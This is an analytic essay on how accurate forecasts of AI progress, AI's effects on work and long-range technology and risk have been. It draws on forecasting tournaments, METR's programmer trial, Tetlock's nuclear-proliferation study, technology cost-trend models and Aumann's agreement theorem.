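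Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, though they had underestimated it in AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. This suggests that the AI experts' better results may partly reflect specialists' enthusiasm for their own subject. It doesn't show that any one person was too optimistic about everything, because the experts in the two fields were different people.

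Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

However, individual participants failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject. One assumed that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation, but it only slightly beat the no-change rule and did not beat the trend rule.

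A simple forecasting rule can be accurate on average and still fail on the questions people care about most. Someone who assumed in 2022 that AI would not change would have been right about many slow-moving quantities but badly wrong about how AI would perform at the Olympiad.

### Accuracy and fear of extinction

Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, so the tournament gives no grounds for dismissing either worried or unworried people as ignorant or poor forecasters.

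The results don't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run questions. If participants were about equally skilled, most of the differences in their scores came from luck, and those differences would not correlate with their views on extinction. A score based on 38 questions is also a rough measure of skill, particularly when several questions depend on the same thing.

Another reason short-range scores couldn't separate the two camps is that both had made similar short-range forecasts, whatever they believed about 2100. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that the participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators.

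More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would therefore favour the experts by a factor of nine, provided people trust Bostrom's judgement, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.1.

### The 2021 contest on mathematics problems

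The tournament's participants had recently seen a similar forecast fail. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest in which forecasters predicted AI's scores on four tests for prize money. On one test, MATH, the best model at the time solved about 7% of the problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022.

Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that Google's Minerva model, announced on June 30, 2022, scored 50.3%. The same forecasters had expected 52% in 2025, so AI had made almost four years of predicted progress in one. When Steinhardt first saw their forecast for 2025, he found it surprisingly high.

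Forecasters also underestimated language models' progress on MMLU, where they expected a top score of 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%. But they overestimated progress on a test of whether image-recognition systems can resist deliberate tampering, where they expected 70.4% and the best system reached 66.6%. All three forecasts covered the same year, so general pessimism about AI can't explain the errors.

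Minerva's result came out during the first month of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants had four more months, until the end of October, to revise their forecasts, but superforecasters still gave AI only a 9.3% chance of reaching the score it later achieved on the same test. Either they treated Minerva's result as a one-time jump or they thought the remaining problems were much harder. METR's Ajeya Cotra made a similar mistake in 2026, when she allowed for faster progress but still underestimated it.

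### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast whether AI would solve one of the problems or substantially help to solve one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median forecast among 277 experts was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

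The experts disagreed widely. A quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that a solution to one of the problems was a year or a year and a half away. Sceptics thought the problems needed deep new ideas that current AI couldn't produce. One expert quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying "anything serious about any of those problems".

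OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. Hassabis had been right about the problem, which press reports had named as Navier-Stokes, and nearly right about the date, but a different company solved it. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code that a computer can check, and independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it the next day (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

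However, the panel's question has not resolved. It follows the Clay Institute's rules, which require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. If AI only helped, five specialists would also have to agree that its contribution was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

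In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute called the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but defended the "unhurried nature" of its evaluation. Under the existing rules, the answer for 2027 will be "no", because two years from September 2026 is September 2028.

The same forecast can therefore look excellent or terrible.

| Deadline | Median expert | Brier score if the 2026 proofs count | Brier score if the institute hasn't accepted one by then |
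|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Using only the third column would be unfair, because the experts knew about the two-year wait and some lowered their forecasts to account for it. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on the panel, gave 2% for 2027 mainly because of the wait. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, both much higher than the median, and said Hassabis's statement had influenced him most. Even 2030 is uncertain under the rules. The only prize awarded so far came more than seven years after the solution was published, and a similar delay for Navier-Stokes would last until late 2033.

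The forecast for 2040 is the fairest test because a wait of a few years for a proof to be accepted makes little difference over such a long period. The median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would at least substantially help solve one of the remaining problems within about 15 years. If the yearly chance was constant and the institute needed two years to accept a proof, that implies about a 7% chance that a solution would appear in the first year. One appeared in almost exactly a year, and another ten weeks later. Even after allowing for the rules, the experts clearly underestimated AI's mathematical ability.

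Forecasters with more recent information did no better. Williams reports that after OpenAI's proof, superforecasters on the panel gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Alpöge announced his proof six weeks before that deadline. If it counts, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

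On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a question by isinlor (2020) asked whether the next of the problems to be solved would be solved by AI. In late 2025, forecasters gave this a 38% chance. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also required the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median forecast among 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge worked with Claude and published code instead of an ordinary paper, so his proof doesn't meet those conditions. The forecasters may still have been far too pessimistic about what AI could do in mathematics, but we can't tell from that question yet.

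### Programmers and their tools

The best-known forecasting error about AI's effect on work went in the other direction. METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 tasks from large software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude models.

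Before the trial, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Economists predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. Instead, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer.

The programmers still believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. People who misjudge work they have just finished can't reliably report how much time AI saves them, so checking whether productivity forecasts came true requires better evidence than surveys.

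The trial tested AI from early 2025 in conditions that didn't favour it. The programmers had worked on their projects for years and knew things about the code that nobody had written down. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions. An inexperienced programmer, or one starting a new project, might have gained much more.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and it reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both confidence intervals included the possibility of no gain. METR believed the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If an experiment leaves out the tasks where AI helps most, the average gain will look too small.

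The experts' forecast of 38% or 39% was badly wrong for early 2025, but it may have been reasonable for the tools available a year or so later. In METR's later pilot, researchers with Claude Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as those with an older model, which is consistent with this. A company that cut its programming staff in early 2025 because of the forecast would still have made a costly mistake.

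### Do forecasters underestimate abilities and overestimate effects?

These results seem to show that people underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how much it will change work. The pattern is plausible, because companies can improve a model much faster than hospitals or software teams can reorganise themselves around it. But there are few cases, and several don't fit the pattern.

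| Forecast | Subject | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, MATH and MMLU | Ability | Too low |
| Steinhardt's contest, tampered images | Ability | Too high |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, four AI tests | Ability | Too low |
| Expert panel, Millennium Prize Problem | Ability | Too low, if the proofs count |
| "AI 2027", progress during 2025 | Ability | Too high |
| Elon Musk, AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Ability | Too high |
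| METR's trial, time saved by programmers | Work | Too high |
| Hinton, radiologists | Work | Too high |
| Sam Altman, AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Work | Too high |
| Dario Amodei, AI writes 90% of code by the end of 2025 | Work | Too high |

The three underestimates of ability are closer to one large surprise than to three separate ones, because they all arose from language models improving faster than most people expected, especially at mathematics. "AI 2027" overestimated how fast the same technology would progress, although Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, later raised their estimate of measurable progress from 65% of the predicted pace to about 75%.

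All four forecasts about work were too high. If errors in either direction were equally likely, that would happen one time in 16. But Altman's and Amodei's forecasts come from *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) by AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that grades the "loudest" public predictions about AI, and Hinton's is famous because it failed. Loud predictions are usually ambitious, since few people become famous for predicting that little will happen. Only METR's trial collected forecasts about work from a chosen group of people before anyone knew the result, and it involved 16 programmers.

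Whether forecasts of AI progress are too high or too low may depend more on who makes them than on what they are about. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts less so. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but Todd thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

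AI Forecast Ledger marks only one of its five settled predictions as correct. That result is compatible with Todd's view, because he treats a prediction that comes true a year late as a near miss, while a strict grader marks it wrong. Ray Kurzweil's score also depends on how the grader treats late predictions.

A better test would compare one person's forecasts of AI's abilities with their forecasts of its effects. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* contains both, and it was much more accurate about AI technology than about society. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, credits him with foreseeing that text predictors would become chatbots, then write "notes to self" to help them reason, then act as agents. He also predicted roughly how much computing the largest training run of 2024 would use. His record supports the view that effects are harder to predict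 than abilities, but a forecast about politics can be wrong without exaggerating AI's influence.

The climate results suggest another possible pattern, which is that people underestimate progress that needs mainly computers and overestimate progress that requires construction or changes in large organisations. Hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines are expensive to build and need customers, permits and supplies. Radiology fits this pattern too, but METR's study of programmers doesn't, because they only had to use a new tool on their own computers.

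The expert panel will eventually allow a fairer comparison, because the same people forecast both kinds of question. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level when the survey began, and to provide daily companionship for 15% of adults. Neither forecast can be checked for several years.

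Driverless cars will provide an earlier test. They made 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024, and the median expert expected them to make 7.3% in 2027. Mayland expected only 2.2%, because he assumed the share would double each year and thought the experts had paid too little attention to regulation and manufacturing. If he is right, the panel will have overestimated how quickly people adopt driverless cars, although it underestimated how soon AI would solve a Millennium problem.

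## When expert long-range forecasts carry information

So far, people have only been able to check AI forecasts that looked about one to three years ahead. Anyone deciding how far to trust a forecast for 2040 or 2100 has to look at other subjects, where the outcomes of some long-range forecasts are already known. A forecast carries information if it is more accurate than a rule that needs no expertise, such as assuming nothing will change or quoting the base rate.

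### Regular environments and quick feedback

The psychologist Gary Klein studied experts who make good decisions quickly, such as fire commanders who can sense that a building is about to collapse. Daniel Kahneman studied how often confident judgments are wrong. He had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would do in combat, but the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless. The two expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition but found that they mostly agreed.

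Kahneman and Klein argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough that present signs reliably point to what will happen, and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse who has cared for many sick newborns can learn to recognise an infection before blood tests detect it. A stock trader may have just as much practice, but can't learn to tell from public information which shares will do best. If that information showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have bid the price up.

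An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether she meets these conditions, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. People can also be expert at one task but not at a closely related one. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting temperature than hail. Finance professionals and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, but their feedback on long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", so they may bring to long-term questions the confidence they earned on easier ones. Hinton had decades of feedback on what neural networks could learn but very little on how hospitals employ radiologists.

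Kahneman and Klein thought nobody could meet their conditions for long-term political forecasts, because "large-scale historical developments are too complex to be forecast". They ask readers to imagine that the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The 20th century would have been very different, but nobody can say how. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of who will rule a country or start a war, but a weaker reason to doubt forecasts of things that depend less on particular people, such as how many adults can read.

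### Tetlock's experts over five years

Their main evidence was Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which they took to show that experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasting. In a more popular version of the claim, experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

Tetlock and colleagues say that the book did not show this. Most of its forecasts looked one, three or five years ahead. Specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, or base rates for economic indicators and changes of leader or policy. But the people from other fields were highly educated and knew a good deal about world affairs, so specialists could fail to beat them and still do much better than chance.

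Accuracy also fell as forecasts extended further into the future, at a rate that varied by region and subject. The book had no results for forecasts beyond five years, so it couldn't show whether longer ones were futile.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked for some longer-range forecasts. Those that looked up to 25 years ahead had all resolved by 2022, though a few about nuclear war run until 2097. In 1988 he asked 13 forecasters how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if a test explosion backed it. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 forecasters and added 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions break away. He chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance.

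Four of the 1988 forecasters specialised in nuclear weapons. In the 1997 group, 11 specialised in nuclear weapons and nine in border disputes or secession. The table gives their average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
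| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| All | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.07 | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

The base-rate columns are hard to beat because they use the true frequency of change in each period, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. Nuclear specialists still clearly beat them at 10 and 25 years. On average, the specialists gave a 72% chance to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%.

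The specialists raised fewer false alarms than the other forecasters, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to exaggerate the danger because more nuclear powers would increase demand for experts on nuclear weapons. When the specialists gave an event more than a 50% chance, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

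Border specialists had no such advantage and did very slightly worse than the other forecasters. Errors also grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. The average Brier score rose by 0.005 a year for borders and 0.002 for nuclear weapons. Because both figures are rounded, the true ratio could be from about 1.8 to 3.7.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand what it takes to build a nuclear bomb much better than they understand what causes a country to break up. A nuclear specialist could forecast fairly well by asking whether a country had an active weapons programme, whether it felt threatened, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions deter it. Forecasts about borders also carried information, since specialists and non-specialists both beat the base rate, but people could have got that information from any well-informed person.

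The study has serious weaknesses, most of which Tetlock and colleagues point out. The samples were small, and forecasters worked quickly, at about one country a minute. They had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to call it zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. Rounding to zero hardly affects the Brier score, but the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty when an event forecast at zero happens, so the researchers counted zero as 1%.

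The nuclear result also depends on very few events. India, Pakistan and North Korea account for every declaration, although the statistical test treats 126 combinations of country and period as if they were separate. Someone who followed those three countries closely would have looked like an excellent forecaster of nuclear weapons everywhere. Tetlock and colleagues tried to address this kind of objection by rescoring the forecasts as if Iran had also acquired a weapon, and the specialists kept their advantage. Their result shows that experts can sometimes forecast accurately 25 years ahead, but it doesn't show how often.

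### How fast errors grow in a measured trend

Long-range forecasts can also come from simple statistical rules. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared such rules with people's judgments. The rules did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. They do especially well where the evidence predicts the outcome only weakly, because, unlike people, they always give the same answer for the same evidence. But building a rule requires many similar cases, and the rule fails if conditions change.

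Technology costs provide many similar cases. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested over 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors to polystyrene. They made each forecast as if from a past date, extending the trend of the previous five years by up to 20 years, and compared it with what happened.

They assume that cost follows a "random walk with drift". Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Using logarithms means that a halving counts as the same size of change whatever the starting cost. Each shock has a permanent effect, so one bad year leaves costs higher in every later year than they would otherwise have been.

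A forecast can then go wrong in two ways. Shocks add up, so if *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *t* years of them contribute *K*²*t* to the expected squared error. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from *m* past yearly changes, and the expected squared error of that estimate is *K*²/*m*. She applies the same mistaken drift for *t* years, which multiplies the mistake by *t* and its square by *t*². Together these give

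expected squared error = *K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

Over a few years, most of the error comes from new shocks, but over decades, most of it comes from mismeasuring the trend. A longer record therefore helps most with distant forecasts. The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of the formula, as a multiple of the error at one year.

| Years ahead | With 10 years of data | With 40 years of data |
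|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 5.4 |

Solar panel costs have fallen by about 10% a year, with a *K* of 0.15. A forecast based on ten years of data would typically be off by about 17% one year ahead and by a factor of two ten years ahead.

The error here grows steadily, whereas in Hinton's fog a driver sees clearly at one distance and nothing at twice that distance. Some predictions even become more reliable at longer horizons. Under the same assumptions, there is a 74% chance that solar panels will be cheaper in one year and a 93% chance in ten, because the trend has longer to outweigh the shocks. Hinton could reply that he was talking about AI's effects on the world, which nobody can plot on a chart. The formula doesn't cover those effects, but it does show that an exponential trend can be predictable ten years ahead.

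Dates are much harder to forecast than costs. If solar panels keep getting 10% cheaper each year, they will cost a tenth of today's price in about 23 years. But a forecaster with ten years of data will typically misjudge that rate by almost 5 percentage points. If the true rate is that much faster or slower, the wait becomes 16 or 44 years. People who agree closely about the pace of AI progress can therefore disagree by decades about when AI will reach some distant level of ability.

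Farmer and Lafond found that the simple formula gives squared errors about half as large as the real ones, because good years tend to follow one another, as do bad years. With a correction for this, the error at ten years is nearly six times the error at one year, instead of about four. Over horizons longer than a decade, progress also tended to be a little slower than the trend implied. Some technologies in their data had abrupt changes in trend, but these were too small or too rare to make the forecasts useless.

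The test was easier than real forecasting in one respect. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement over their whole recorded history, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop. The resulting error estimates therefore apply to technologies that kept improving, and anyone who uses them for AI is assuming that AI will keep improving too.

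A different formula wouldn't have helped much. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). The best was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. But Farmer and Lafond describe it as roughly tied with extending the cost trend over time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when one method makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar one in the same direction, so averaging the two gives little protection against a surprise.

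### Experts against cost models

In 2021 Jing Meng, Laura Diaz Anadon and two colleagues published *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took experts' past forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019, worked out what four simple models would have predicted from the data available at the time, and compared both with the real costs.

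The models' ranges contained the real cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. The experts' ranges were often too narrow, and their newer ranges for 2030 are also mostly narrower than the models'. None of the tested forecasts extended more than ten years ahead, and the costs of energy technologies tend to move together, so the six technologies are not independent tests. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models are usually better.

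Both methods overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the reason is that government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once. Neither the forecasts based on past data nor those made by experts accounted for a change of that size.

Batteries are an even clearer case. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which pointed to battery packs costing about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024.

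Experts may do better if researchers ask them about things they can observe. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which engineers rate how complicated a technology's design is and how much it must be adapted for each customer, without predicting costs. Researchers then use earlier technologies with similar ratings to estimate how fast costs will fall. When they tried this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. The researchers already knew those costs, so a test on technologies whose costs are still unknown would be stronger evidence.

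Models are less reliable for young technologies because there is little data on them. *The structure of technological learning* looks at machines that make hydrogen from water. Forecasters who agree on how fast producers learn can still predict very different costs, depending on whether they assume that producers in one country learn from producers elsewhere. The data can't yet show which assumption is right, so forecasters with a model still have to use judgment to choose between them.

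### Forecasts that change the outcome

Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early 20th-century doctor who was famous for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was infecting people, so all of the quick, clear feedback he got was misleading.

Technology forecasts can be self-fulfilling in a less harmful way. Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, was more accurate because chipmakers spent decades treating it as a schedule to keep to.

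Warnings usually work in the opposite direction. Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance of happening if nobody acts. For each percentage point in a published forecast, governments cut that risk by 2% of its original size. If a forecaster publishes 20%, governments cut the risk by 40%, to 12%, and her forecast is wrong. She would be right only if she published about 14.3%, because governments would then cut the risk to the same figure.

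Sometimes no single probability can be accurate, because governments respond to the forecast. Suppose they ignore any forecast of 10% or less, leaving the risk at 20%, but respond to a higher one by cutting the risk to 2%. Then a forecast of 10% or less is too low, and a higher one is too high. The forecaster can instead give two probabilities, 20% if governments do nothing and 2% if they act. These are more useful to governments, but people can check only the one whose condition comes true.

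Forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons can also affect the outcome they predict. Governments that saw a high risk of proliferation could speed up their own programmes or press for disarmament. Tetlock's forecasters had less reason than most to worry about this, since he had promised them anonymity and their answers could hardly have influenced India or Pakistan. But Hinton's estimate of extinction risk reaches millions of people, and he wants it to change what governments do.

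### Five conditions applied to AI

This research suggests that a long-range forecast is more likely to carry information when the thing being forecast changes slowly or regularly, there is a long series of data on it, forecasters have had feedback on similar cases, people can later tell what happened, and the forecast has little influence on the outcome. These five conditions are a rough guide, not a scoring system, because failing one badly can matter more than meeting the other four.

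| Condition | Computing cost in 2035 | Task performance in 2028 | Employment in 2040 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow or regular change | Fast but fairly regular | Fast, and recently faster | Slow so far | No past cases |
| Long data series | Decades | About seven years | Decades | None |
| Feedback on similar cases | Many technologies | Every few months | A few earlier technologies | None |
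| Clear resolution | Yes, if the question names a measure | Only if the tests keep up | Yes for jobs, no for AI's share | Yes, but with nobody left to record it |
| Little influence on the outcome | Some influence | Some influence | Considerable influence | Forecasters often want to influence it |

**Computing cost in 2035** comes closest to meeting all five. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year over 38 years. If that rate had held since then and continued until 2035, a transistor would cost about a ninetieth of what it does in 2026. Their corrected formula gives a 95% range from 11 to 740 times cheaper. Memory chips had larger yearly shocks, so their range is wider, from 2 to 1,600 times cheaper.

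Even the memory range is useful, since it puts the chance of prices staying the same below 2.5%. But a company planning a data centre for 2035 would need a much narrower range. It would also need newer data, because both series are old and the cost of running AI depends on more than transistors and memory. A forecaster should therefore fit the trend to the exact quantity in the question, such as the price of a fixed number of calculations on the cheapest suitable chip.

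Forecasts of **task performance in 2028** extend only two years ahead. With seven years of data, the formula implies that their typical error is only 1.5 times that of a one-year forecast. Forecasters also get feedback every few months, when companies release new models.

The formula assumes a constant drift, but the growth of task length appears to have sped up. Over two years, task length would grow about 11-fold at the old doubling time of seven months and about 100-fold at the recent one of 3.6 months. Both are large increases, so forecasting that AI will improve a lot on these tests is much safer than forecasting by how much.

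Forecasters also need tests that will still be in use in 2028, because no one can resolve a forecast about a test that no longer exists.

Employment in 2040 seems in some ways suited to long-range forecasting. Governments have counted jobs for decades, the total usually changes slowly, and the 2040 figures will settle most questions about it. A forecaster who extends the trend will probably do well if AI has little effect.

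But people ask about employment in 2040 because they want to know whether AI will break the trend, and past employment figures contain little evidence about that. Energy forecasters faced a similar problem when policy and markets changed the whole sector, and both the experts and the models missed the change. Only a few earlier technologies, such as electricity and computers, changed work on a comparable scale, and each took decades, so no economist has had much practice at forecasting such changes. Forecasting jobs is therefore more like forecasting borders than nuclear weapons. Well-informed people may know something useful, but no settled theory gives specialists an advantage.

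The forecasts may also change the result. Students avoid occupations that they expect AI to take over, which can create a shortage of workers that keeps wages high, and governments may respond by funding retraining or restricting some uses of AI. Even in 2040, when the number of people with jobs is known, economists will still have to estimate what it would have been without AI. Economists will at least get some feedback sooner from forecasts for 2030, such as the expert panel's estimate that American white-collar employment will grow by 2%.

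Forecasts of **extinction by 2100** meet almost none of the conditions. The closest parallel in Tetlock's study is a 1997 question about the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945.

| Years ahead | Nuclear weapons specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear attack occurred in the first 25 years, so the specialists, who had given lower probabilities, scored better than everyone else. If one had occurred, they would have scored worse. The absence of an attack is also weak evidence about how large the risk was, because even a true risk of 5% a year would have left a 28% chance of 25 years without one.

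The specialists' good record on the spread of nuclear weapons doesn't help readers decide whose forecast for 2097 to believe, because the two groups' average forecasts for that year are almost the same. Individual forecasts differed a great deal, though, and the differences reflected forecasters' general views of how the world works, especially at longer horizons. Forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher probabilities of nuclear war, and this relationship was stronger at 100 years (a correlation of 0.77 in absolute value) than at 10 years (0.55).

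Extinction by AI is even harder to forecast than nuclear war, because people have used nuclear weapons in war and come close to using them again, whereas nobody has seen an AI of the kind Hinton fears. A specialist may well understand how such a system could escape human control, just as a nuclear specialist understands how a war could start. That knowledge can help governments decide what to guard against, but experience with today's AI can't show whether a specialist who put the chance of extinction at 10% should have said 1% or 30%.

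## Why experts still disagree when they share the evidence

A researcher who puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 30% have usually read many of the same papers and watched the same AI systems improve. Each also knows roughly what the other thinks. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people in this position would have to agree.

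*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* sets out conditions under which two people's final probabilities must be identical, even if they never show each other their evidence. Both must start from the same probabilities and update them rationally as they learn. Their rationality and their conclusions must also be common knowledge, meaning that both people know these things, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

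Suppose Ann and Ben both start by giving a disaster a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. Ann finds evidence that is three times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it isn't, so her odds rise to 3 to 9, which is 25%. Ben finds separate evidence that is only a third as likely if the disaster is coming, so his estimate falls to 3.6%. When Ann tells him her estimate, he can work out how strong her evidence is because he knows where she started. He multiplies his odds by three, which returns him to 10%. Ann uses his estimate in the same way, dividing her odds by three, and also arrives at 10%.

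Experts who share the same evidence can still disagree if they start with different estimates. Suppose Ann puts the chance of a disaster at 20% and Ben puts it at 0.12%. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it isn't. Ann's estimate should rise to 71% and Ben's to 1.2%. Both have responded correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 70.

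In Aumann's sense, a starting point includes both a person's first guess and how strongly they think each possible piece of evidence would point to each outcome. Two economists who read the same study but put its results into different models therefore don't share a starting point. This happens in disputes about AI. Experts in these disputes also sometimes answer different questions, in which case the theorem doesn't apply, or doubt that the other side's estimates are honest and well reasoned.

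### Two models of economic growth

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates AI's effect on productivity using Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, the gain for the whole economy is the share of tasks that AI affects times the average cost saving on those tasks.

He starts from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the American economy. Companies could profitably automate about 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. In early experiments, AI cut labour costs by about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. The gain in productivity is then

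0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

That is about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks, he gets less than 0.53%.

Acemoglu's calculation leaves out AI's effect on scientific research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes him for dismissing this effect in a single sentence while claiming to cover the whole economy. It suggests that even a mild change, such as more fields using large amounts of computing to make discoveries, could double productivity growth.

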